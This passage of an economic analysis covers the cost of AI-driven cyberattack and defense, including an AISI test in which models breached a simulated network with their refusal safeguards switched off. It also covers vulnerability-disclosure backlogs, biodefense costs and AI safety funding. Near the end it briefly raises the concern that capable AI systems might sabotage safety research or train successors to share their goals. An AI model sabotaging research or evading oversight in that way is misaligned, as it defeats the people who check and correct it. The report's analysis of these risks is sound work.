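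If one successful patch offsets one successful attack, dividing the cost of an attack by the cost of a patch gives a crude estimate of θ. Codex with o4-mini spent about $1.15 per successful attack and 58 cents per successful patch, so θ would be about 2. A custom agent with GPT-4.1 spent $5 on all 40 attack tasks and succeeded at 22, or about 23 cents per success. Its patches cost $1.45 each, so θ would be about 0.16. The estimate therefore favors defense for Codex and attack for the custom agent, although both were tested on the same flaws.

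Across all eight agents, successful patches were worth $69,508 and successful detections $9,700. Those totals include the same flaw once for every agent that solved it. The best single agents earned $14,422 for patching and $3,720 for detection, a ratio of about 4 to 1, compared with about 7 to 1 for the totals.

The benchmark assigns no dollar value to successful attacks because their harm is hard to estimate. A flaw that earned its finder $500 might let a thief steal millions or nothing. The patching scores also overstate how well the agents can defend, because each agent received a description of the flaw. Real defenders have to find the flaw first, and these 2025 agents rarely could. Newer models are much better at finding flaws. According to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), models found under 20 percent of the flaws in another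 benchmark, CyberGym, at the start of 2025 and over 85 percent in 2026.

### Attacking a hardened network for $168

DARPA reported an average cost of about $152 per task for finding and fixing software flaws in the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. The competing systems found 54 flaws that the organizers had planted in real software and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 that nobody had planted. The $152 is the cost per attempt, whether or not it produced a repair, and excludes the cost of developing the systems.

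The best recent figure for attack comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which built a simulated company network called Zero Energy. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two OpenAI models compromised the network without human help in every completed run. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives the costs:

| Model | Successful runs | Median cost |
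|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | $168 |

The cheapest run cost about $50 and took five hours and 18 minutes.

AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the network, with advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Security experts reviewed the design, and nobody deliberately left a way in. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to get all the way through an easier AISI network that did have a deliberate way in. AISI reported that the model succeeded in only three of ten attempts.

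Four features of the December test made the attack easier than a real one would be:

- AISI switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse to help with hacking.
- The network had automated controls, but no security team was watching it or responding.
- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, as if an intruder already had a foothold.
- The network was smaller than most companies' and had no real users or cloud services. This gave the models less to navigate, although it also gave them fewer possible ways in.

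The $168 therefore covers only the computing for an unopposed attack from a favorable starting point. A criminal would also have to choose a target, get a foothold, avoid detection and find a way to profit. But AISI considers the result a lower bound on what the models can do, and a determined attacker could try many times.

The $168 is the cost of breaking into a whole network, while DARPA's $152 is the cost of examining a piece of software, and the tests took place 16 months apart. The similar figures therefore don't show that attack and defense cost about the same. If prices fell at the 13-fold yearly rate Roodman estimated, the $152 task would cost about $5 by December 2026.

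The network's owner could run a trial attack of the same kind for a few hundred dollars, but AISI's test didn't measure the cost of fixing the weaknesses the trial would reveal.

### Proofs that software won't crash

Formal verification can show that software has no flaws of a particular kind, which finding flaws one at a time cannot do. A programmer states precisely what the software must never do and writes a mathematical proof that it never does, and a small program called a proof checker confirms every step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this method suits AI well, because the checker rejects a wrong proof and the model has to try again.

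The obstacle to formal verification has been labor. In the best-known example, verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025).

In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries (code that other programs reuse). Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, reports that the libraries came from a Google project for testing open-source software. Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that earlier testing had missed, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

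Comparing 123 libraries with one operating system kernel exaggerates the progress, because the seL4 proof covers much more, showing that the kernel does what its specification requires. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the new proofs cover 239 starting points for tests and show that the programs won't crash or misuse memory on inputs under 64 megabytes. A program that meets this standard could still show one patient's records to another. The proofs also assume a simplified model of one type of chip and operating system.

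Theorem's earlier project, *lf-lean*, gives a better idea of the labor saved. AI models translated 1,276 statements from a textbook into another proof language and proved the translations correct. People spent about two days on six especially hard statements. Theorem estimates that the whole job would have taken people about two years and nine months. At 250 working days a year, the models reduced labor more than 300-fold, but this figure leaves out the cost of computing and the time spent building the system. Textbook exercises are also tidier than working software, such as a hospital's.

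If these methods keep improving, the shortage will be of people who can decide what to prove and persuade software developers to maintain the proofs, which may no longer apply when the code changes.

### Who fixes what AI finds?

AI now finds flaws much faster than people can repair them. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* that Claude found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks, 14 of them serious. Those 14 equal almost a fifth of the serious flaws Mozilla fixed in Firefox in all of 2025, or roughly ten weeks of repairs at that year's pace.

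Mozilla has paid engineers, but many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for the flaws its models have found in open-source software. These are the totals for November 2:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
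| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Reports go to the maintainers, the people who look after a project's code. Only about one in eight reported flaws has a patch, and the backlog is growing. By May 22, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 patches, according to *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). Over the next five months or so, Anthropic reported about 3,500 more flaws and learned of only 532 more patches, so the number of reported flaws without a patch rose from about 1,500 to almost 4,500.

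*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security firm VulnCheck, reports worse results. VulnCheck counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, 15 more than in September. According to Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), VulnCheck counted another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. VulnCheck calls the result a staggering failure.

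The figure of 217 undercounts repairs. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that it includes only entries with the status "fixed", while Anthropic's 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a repair, even if they never answered the report. Neither total includes repairs that companies such as Microsoft make to their own software after using the model. KIberblick also notes that VulnCheck sells data on software flaws and ends its critique with an advertisement for its products.

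The backlog may be smaller than it looks. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its reports to maintainers without outside review, in some cases because the maintainers asked for them, and some may be false alarms. According to VulnCheck, 34 published reports went to curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. The project rejected 19, rated six as low in severity and had yet to decide on the other nine. False alarms also take time to check. Claude reported five supposedly confirmed flaws in curl in May, and hours of checking left only one, which was minor.

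Anthropic says human review is also its slowest step, and it has confirmed many flaws that it hasn't yet had the capacity to report. KIberblick runs a much smaller search. It checks every finding before contacting a project, and it supplies evidence. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and the projects have fixed 80 percent of them. These figures come from the company itself, and the 15 projects may not be typical, but the results suggest that careful checking saves maintainers time.

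More spending on scanning would therefore do little by itself, but paying for reviewers and maintainers' time could help. A patch also protects only the people who install it, and Anthropic's totals don't include how many have done so.

### Which flaws do attackers use?

Attackers use only about 1.4 percent of the flaws that researchers record, according to VulnCheck figures reported by the technology site Clubic in November 2026. VulnCheck says the share has stayed near that level even as the number of recorded flaws has surged. If the almost 4,500 unpatched flaws in Anthropic's backlog were typical, attackers would use about 60 of them. Fixing those first would remove most of the immediate danger, but nobody knows in advance which flaws attackers will use.

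VulnCheck counted 93,450 flaws published in 2026 by early November. If attackers use 1.4 percent of them, that would be about 1,300. The percentage has stayed steady while the number of recorded flaws has roughly doubled since 2025, so the number that attackers use has probably doubled too.

VulnCheck also found that attackers had used only two of the 442 flaws Anthropic is credited with finding, or 0.45 percent. It presents this as evidence that the danger was exaggerated. At the typical rate, attackers would have used about six, which is only about four more. The low rate could also mean that defenders repaired the flaws before attackers learned of them, which was the purpose of the project.

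Many attacks don't need a new flaw. The NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks in November 2026, according to CyberScoop. It said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, and that good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them. Good practice includes installing updates promptly and requiring a second proof of identity at login. These measures have existed for years, so the main obstacle for most organizations is putting them in place.

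AISI's test suggests that standard security practices may not be enough for much longer, because the models found ways through Zero Energy even though it followed many of them. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that after the test, the NCSC said organizations must reassess their resilience. The two NCSC statements are consistent, because the first concerns attacks that criminals have already made and the second concerns what stronger models could do.

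Criminals may soon have access to such models. In 2025, freely downloadable open-weight models trailed the best models by 6 to 10 months in AISI's internal cyber evaluations. The gap was narrower in tests covering models up to February 2026. AISI cautions that open-weight models might not match the larger jumps in ability that came afterwards.

### What a biological attack costs

No comparable price exists for a biological attack, and publishing one would be dangerous. Researchers have instead measured whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models or only the internet while attempting a core set of tasks in a real laboratory.

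About 5 percent of participants with AI completed the core tasks, compared with about 7 percent of those without it, which was not a significant difference. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks, but this could have been due to chance. So few people finished in either group that the trial could not rule out a moderate benefit. It also tested models from mid-2025, which are much less capable than those of late 2026.

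The result does support one difference between biology and cybersecurity. AISI's models carried out every step of the attack, while a person in a laboratory still has to handle materials, notice mistakes and repeat failed work. A model's advice can improve faster than a person's manual skill, which gives defenders some time, though less if the attacker is already a trained biologist.

### Why masks don't get cheaper like software

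The cost of physical protection depends on how many people and buildings need it. Three rough calculations for the United States show the scale. Their prices and quantities are assumptions unless the text credits an official figure.

**Protective equipment.** In early 2020, American health officials estimated that a severe pandemic could require 3.5 billion disposable N95 masks in a year. The national stockpile had about 12 million. At $1 each, 3.5 billion masks would cost $3.5 billion, or $700 million a year if they were replaced every five years. Reusable respirators could cost less. Giving a $30 respirator to each of 50 million essential workers would cost $1.5 billion, or $150 million a year if the respirators lasted ten years, plus the cost of replacement filters.

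**Germicidal light.** Suppose 100,000 schools each put two lamps in each of 30 rooms, and each lamp costs $500 to buy and $300 to install. The total is $4.8 billion, excluding electricity and replacements. If the price of a lamp fell by half, the total would fall by only 31 percent, because installing the six million lamps would still cost $1.8 billion.

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's national wastewater monitoring program has cost about $125 million a year, or roughly 37 cents per American. It mainly looks for known pathogens. Detecting an unfamiliar one costs more because it requires reading much more of the genetic material in each sample.

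Copying a program costs almost nothing, but each additional mask takes as much material as the first, and somebody has to store, deliver and eventually replace it.

AI can make a mask or lamp cheaper to design, but design is usually a small part of the total cost. If design is 10 percent of the total and AI makes it 13 times cheaper, the total falls by about 9 percent. The same reduction in the cost of computing would make a software scan 92 percent cheaper if computing were its only cost.

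Physical technologies can become much cheaper through mass production and better engineering, as solar panels did. Sequencing a human genome cost about $100 million in 2001 and now costs well under $1,000. Cheaper sequencing lowers the cost of pathogen monitoring, although staff still have to collect and process the samples.

Each of these defenses has a different main limit. The limit for masks is money, because a government has to keep paying for a stockpile through years when nobody needs it. For germicidal light, adoption matters at least as much as money. Building owners pay for the lamps, but the benefits go mostly to the people inside, and many owners will wait for official standards and stronger evidence from occupied buildings. Monitoring depends on steady public funding, and the Trump administration's budget request for fiscal 2026 would have cut the wastewater program to about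 $25 million.

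## How much should be spent on defense, and could the money be used?

Published targets for AI safety spending would require between $4 billion and several trillion dollars in 2026. Philanthropies, governments and labs will spend or promise about $3.6 billion that year. Fortunes made from AI could soon add billions of dollars a year, but the field may have too few people to use the money well for the first few years.

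### Putting a price on extinction

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) starts from the roughly $10 million at which U.S. agencies value preventing one death when they write safety rules. At that value, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of GDP per person (about $85,000).

Jones's economic model has four main inputs:

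- AI has a 1 percent chance of causing human extinction in about ten years if nobody spends anything to prevent it.
- Spending can remove at most half of that risk.
- Spending one full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part.
- The welfare of future generations counts for nothing.

If *g* is total spending, measured in years of GDP, the remaining risk in percent is:

**0.5 + 0.5 × (1/2)^g**

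The model compares this reduction with the consumption people give up. According to the model, the United States should spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. The table shows how other inputs change this result.

| Change from the baseline | Best yearly spending, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
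| Risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable part | 7.2% |
| The danger is 20 years away | 10.2% |
| One future generation counts | 29.5% |

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn at random from wide ranges. The best budget averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent of the runs and zero in 33 percent, where the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it.

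These results look too high given Jones's own value of life. Ten years of spending at 15.8 percent would cost about $134,000 per person and lower each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth only $33,000 at $10 million per life. The March 2025 version of the model seems to count all ten years of spending when calculating the reduction in risk, but only a tenth of it when calculating the cost.

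With the full cost included, the best budget at a 1 percent risk is zero. Spending becomes worthwhile once the risk exceeds about 2.4 percent, and the best budget rises to 8.3 percent of GDP at a 5 percent risk and 15.8 percent at a 10 percent risk. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question, although their estimates covered a period longer than ten years. Counting one future generation would justify spending about 5 percent of GDP even at a 1 percent risk.

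American GDP is roughly $30 trillion, so 1 percent of it is about $300 billion a year, more than 80 times what the world will spend on AI safety in 2026. The model doesn't account for whether anyone could spend that much effectively.

### A third of research budgets

In 2024 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. The 6 percent of research computing that Anthropic reported for one week in July 2026 is less than a fifth of that share.

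The best-known promise by a lab came in 2023, when OpenAI pledged to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligent AI over the next four years. It dissolved the team responsible within a year. Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the share would have shrunk quickly, because the pledge covered a fixed amount of computing power. If OpenAI's total quadruples every year, 20 percent of the 2023 amount is 5 percent of the total after one year and about 0.3 percent after three.

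### What more safety computing might achieve

The economist Li Gan's November paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), models the effect of moving a lab's computing power into safety research. It covers 18 months at one lab, from the first AI that can fully automate coding to one that outperforms top human experts at nearly everything. At first the lab devotes 50 percent of its computing power to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers.

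In the model, the danger is that humans permanently lose control of AI, and this danger grows as the AI improves. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces all later danger by the same proportion. A regulator allows the lab to take computing power from customers until they have lost 11.5 percent of the service they would have received in those 18 months, or about two months' worth. Capability research continues at full speed.

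| Use of the extra safety computing | Safety's share of computing | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 75% |
| Spread evenly | 14.8% | 57.7% |
| Early, with one change | 25.8%, then 5% | 52.1% |
| Early, in twelve steps | over a third, falling to 5% by halfway | 51.0% |

Early safety work is worth more because its results protect against everything that comes later. Customers also lose less, since the models they have to give up are still relatively weak.

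If the chance of catastrophe starts at 25 percent instead of 75 percent, the twelve-step plan lowers it to 14 percent. The plan removes about half of the total danger in both cases, and would do the same if the chance started at 5 percent, so this result isn't independent evidence. The starting probabilities are assumptions, and the model gives no basis for choosing among them.

The size of the reduction depends most on how productive safety research is assumed to be. Gan didn't measure this. The forecasting group AI Futures Project had guessed that a strict safety regime could lower the risk from 75 percent to 40 percent, and Gan treats that guess as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start. Under that assumption, a year of safety research at the lab's original 5 percent share removes nearly two thirds of the danger.

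Several other assumptions also matter:

- Half of the learning about safety needs no dedicated computing, and the other half has diminishing returns. Doubling safety's share from 5 to 10 percent therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth.
- Methods developed on weak models work just as well on much stronger ones. If they don't, early research is worth less.
- The danger ends when the 18 months do.

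In the model, slowing capability research is cheaper than taking the computing from customers once that research uses more than 64 percent of a lab's computing. Gan notes that at least 73 percent of Anthropic's computing spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers, although that includes computing for people who use Claude for free.

### Minimum shares set by law

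AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes that the government require labs to use at least 70 percent of their computing to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for making AI more capable. Safety research would get at least five times as much computing as capability research, whereas today capability research gets more.

A lab could try to pass off capability research as safety research. To discourage this, the proposal would require labs to publish the code and results of their safety work, with limited exceptions, so a lab that cheated would give its discoveries to competitors. But labs might then keep their best models and methods out of safety experiments, which would make the research less useful. AI Futures Project would therefore start with a minimum of about 5 percent, low enough to do little harm even if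 labs spent it all on capability, and raise it once the rules worked. Labs could also meet the requirement by donating computing power to safety nonprofits.

The table converts the targets into dollars for 2026. The $72 billion is a rough estimate of research spending at OpenAI and Anthropic, including salaries. The $79 billion is what the two companies will spend on all their computing.

| Target | Applied to | Amount |
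|---|---|---|
| Jones, average of all runs: 8.1% | US GDP, $30 trillion | $2.4 trillion |
| Jones, lower benchmark: 1% | US GDP, $30 trillion | $300 billion |
| Bengio and co-authors: one third | research budgets, $72 billion | $24 billion |
| AI Futures Project, full minimum: 25% | all computing, $79 billion | $20 billion |
| Gan, spread evenly: 14.8% | all computing, $79 billion | $12 billion |
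| AI Futures Project, starting minimum: 5% | all computing, $79 billion | $4 billion |

Even the starting minimum is nearly four times the about $1.1 billion that the two labs will spend on safety computing this year. The proposals based on shares of computing are easier to carry out than Jones's because the labs already have the chips and would only have to use them differently.

### Forty billion dollars a year, for every cause

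Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, told Semafor that people and institutions that own shares in AI companies could add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. He based this on a May estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the new charitable assets would total $370 billion, and on the assumption that donors give away 10 percent of them each year. The $40 billion covers every cause, including global health and animal welfare. Americans gave $617 billion to charity in 2025, so this would increase total giving by less than 7 percent.

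The 10 percent is uncertain. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, the political theorist Rob Reich says that wealthy people have tended to give away only 1 to 1.5 percent a year. $370 billion yields under $6 billion a year at 1.5 percent, and $18.5 billion at 5 percent, the minimum for American private foundations.

Reich also worries about donor-advised funds, accounts that give donors an immediate tax deduction but set no deadline for giving the money to charity. Berger replies that these funds pay out around 20 percent a year on average, although Reich points out that the average includes accounts that pay out nothing. Reich thinks the estimate could also be too low, since donors who expect AI to transform the world within ten years have good reason to give quickly. Berger warned in the same conversation that the assets depend on the valuations of two volatile companies.

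The largest personal pledge comes from Anthropic's seven co-founders, who say they will give away 80 percent of their wealth. Its value has changed quickly:

- In January, Fortune (2026) cited an estimate of $3.7 billion per founder, which made the pledge worth about $21 billion.
- In October, according to Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, the founders held about $99 billion in stock.
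- At the price of Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO) in November, the pledge was worth $112 billion, according to Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*.

Canelakes (2026) points out in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that the company's own filing describes the pledge as voluntary and revocable. The founders also haven't promised any particular share of the money to AI safety. Anthropic plans to put 5 percent of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the IPO valuation of $1.5 trillion, into a separate public benefit fund. It also matches employees' donations by up to three to one. Employees may give away large sums too, but Pollard reports that many can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027.

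### A scenario for 2028

Pierre Chuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, estimates how much of this money might reach AI safety, narrowly defined. His July scenario covers two sources of money, the OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI and the wealth of Anthropic's founders. For each, he estimates how much the owners can turn into cash, how much of that they give away in a year, and how much of the giving goes to AI safety. He calls the result a scenario, not a forecast.

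| Year | Money available | Money the field can use well |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $0.22 billion | – |
| 2027 | $0.41 billion | – |
| 2028 | $6.84 billion | $0.92 billion |
| 2033 | $6.84 billion | at least $6.84 billion |
| 2035 | $6.84 billion | $14.86 billion |

The jump in 2028 comes from assuming that the holdings of Anthropic's founders and the OpenAI Foundation become easy to sell that year. The founders supply $3.68 billion of the new money and the foundation $3.17 billion, even though the foundation's assets are nearly three times as large. The field can use only about 13 percent of the total at first. From 2028 to 2032, about $20 billion would have to be saved for later or spent on training people and building organizations. The scenario's figures imply that the amount the field can use grows by nearly half every year until 2035.

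The starting point of $220 million looks too low. Recipients could probably use about $403 million from philanthropies in 2025, and a narrower definition of AI safety explains only some of the difference. The low estimate of what they can use in 2026 is $920 million, the same amount Chuzeville expected the field to be able to use in 2028.

If the field can use $920 million in 2026 and that amount grows as quickly as the scenario implies, the field could use about $2 billion in 2028. It could use all of the available money by about 2031, two years earlier than in the scenario, and the unused total would be roughly half as large. These estimates are still uncertain, because a group that receives a large grant may not spend it well.

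Anthropic's listing could bring some of the scenario's money forward a year, to 2027, once employees and founders are free to sell. It may also increase the amount. Chuzeville valued the founders' contribution at $78.3 billion, close to what the pledge was worth before the listing. If that contribution is worth $112 billion, the same assumptions give $5.3 billion a year from the founders and $8.4 billion in total. More money would then go unused unless the field also grew faster.

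### Too few people and organizations

At $400,000 per person, including overhead, $6.84 billion a year would pay for about 17,000 people. The EA Crux Project counted 1,100 people in AI safety organizations in 2025.

The people who choose the grants are even scarcer. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Julian Hazell (2026) estimates that there are 30 to 60 worldwide. If they split all $6.84 billion equally, each would handle $114 million to $228 million a year. Finding promising people and persuading them to start organizations takes more staff time per dollar than judging applications. Coefficient closed one open call for applications partly to free its staff for this recruiting, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*.

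One reply is that the money can be spent on computing instead of hiring. Giving each of those 1,100 people $2 million of computing a year would cost $2.2 billion. The computing could run larger experiments or AI agents that do some of the research. This would help most where a machine can check the answer, as with mathematical proofs.

However, computing is only a partial substitute. In Gan's model, quadrupling safety's share of a lab's computing from 5 to 20 percent speeds up learning by only half. AI agents can also produce results faster than people can check them, as has already happened with software flaws. And AI Futures Project worries that capable AI systems might sabotage research or train the next model to share their own goals. Researchers who leave safety work to such systems would need a way to tell whether the systems can be trusted, which is one of the problems the research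 is supposed to solve.

Some of the unused money in Chuzeville's scenario could instead go to other kinds of defense. Buying and installing the masks, reusable respirators and school lamps priced earlier would cost about $9.8 billion, roughly half of that money. This would require factories, warehouses and electricians, but hardly any AI researchers. Engineered pandemics are one of the ways an AI could do enormous harm, so even donors who care only about AI safety may have reason to support this spending.

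Donors could also wait to give. Their money might earn a return, and by the early 2030s there may be enough good organizations to use it. But if dangerous systems arrive before then, the saved money will have bought no protection. Gan finds that early safety research is worth the most, which favors building those organizations now, even if some of the first grants are wasted.

### What happens if AI shares fall?

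Most of the new money would come from shares in two AI companies, so a fall in AI stocks would reduce the wealth of nearly all the new donors at once. A 30 percent drop from the IPO price would cut the founders' pledge by about $34 billion.

This problem is smaller at first because the field can use only a limited amount of money. If a crash cut the $6.84 billion in Chuzeville's scenario by 70 percent, about $2 billion a year would be left, roughly what the field could use in 2028. The loss would matter more in later years, after organizations had hired in expectation of larger grants. Donors might also stop giving until their shares recovered.

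If the shares fall because AI progress has stalled, some of the danger has probably receded as well. A crash caused by high interest rates or by competition from cheap models would be worse, because capabilities would keep improving while safety budgets shrank.

Donors can protect their grants by selling shares early and holding the proceeds in something safer. A donor-advised fund that does this has one advantage to weigh against Reich's criticism, because its idle money at least survives a crash. Paying for several years of a group's work in advance protects the group even better.

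### Who pays the inspectors?

After AI agents broke into the developer platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI asked Redwood Research to help analyze the breach. Redwood had received $36 million from Coefficient the previous November. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) uses this case to argue that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on what those companies are worth. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, Mills (2026) similarly describes a lack of trust in independent safety groups, which comes partly from some evaluators' close ties to the industry and partly from the research community's reliance on a small pool of funders.

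Suppose an evaluator finds that a new Claude model is too dangerous to release, and Anthropic's shares fall 5 percent. The founders' pledge loses $5.6 billion in value. If those founders also fund the evaluator, its staff know that their report cost their donors billions. That knowledge can affect how they word the next report, even if nobody threatens them.

The objection applies more to future grants than to past ones, since most of Coefficient's money so far has come from a Facebook fortune. Berger told Semafor that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation." He also argued that groups like Redwood would not exist without philanthropy, that government institutes have had trouble keeping staff, and that companies shouldn't regulate themselves. These are good reasons to accept the money, but they don't remove the conflict of interest.

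Donors could reduce this conflict of interest by selling their shares before funding evaluators, or by giving to a pooled fund that chooses the evaluators without consulting donors. Long grants with no conditions would also help, because a group with three years of money in the bank can risk displeasing its donors.

Public money would avoid the need for such donors. Jones ends his paper by asking whether governments should tax the chips used for AI and spend the revenue on safety research. A tax equal to 1 percent of the capital spending planned by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta for 2026 would raise about $7.3 billion, twice what the world will spend on AI safety this year. The revenue would still fall if the companies built less, but no donor could withdraw it over a report they disliked.
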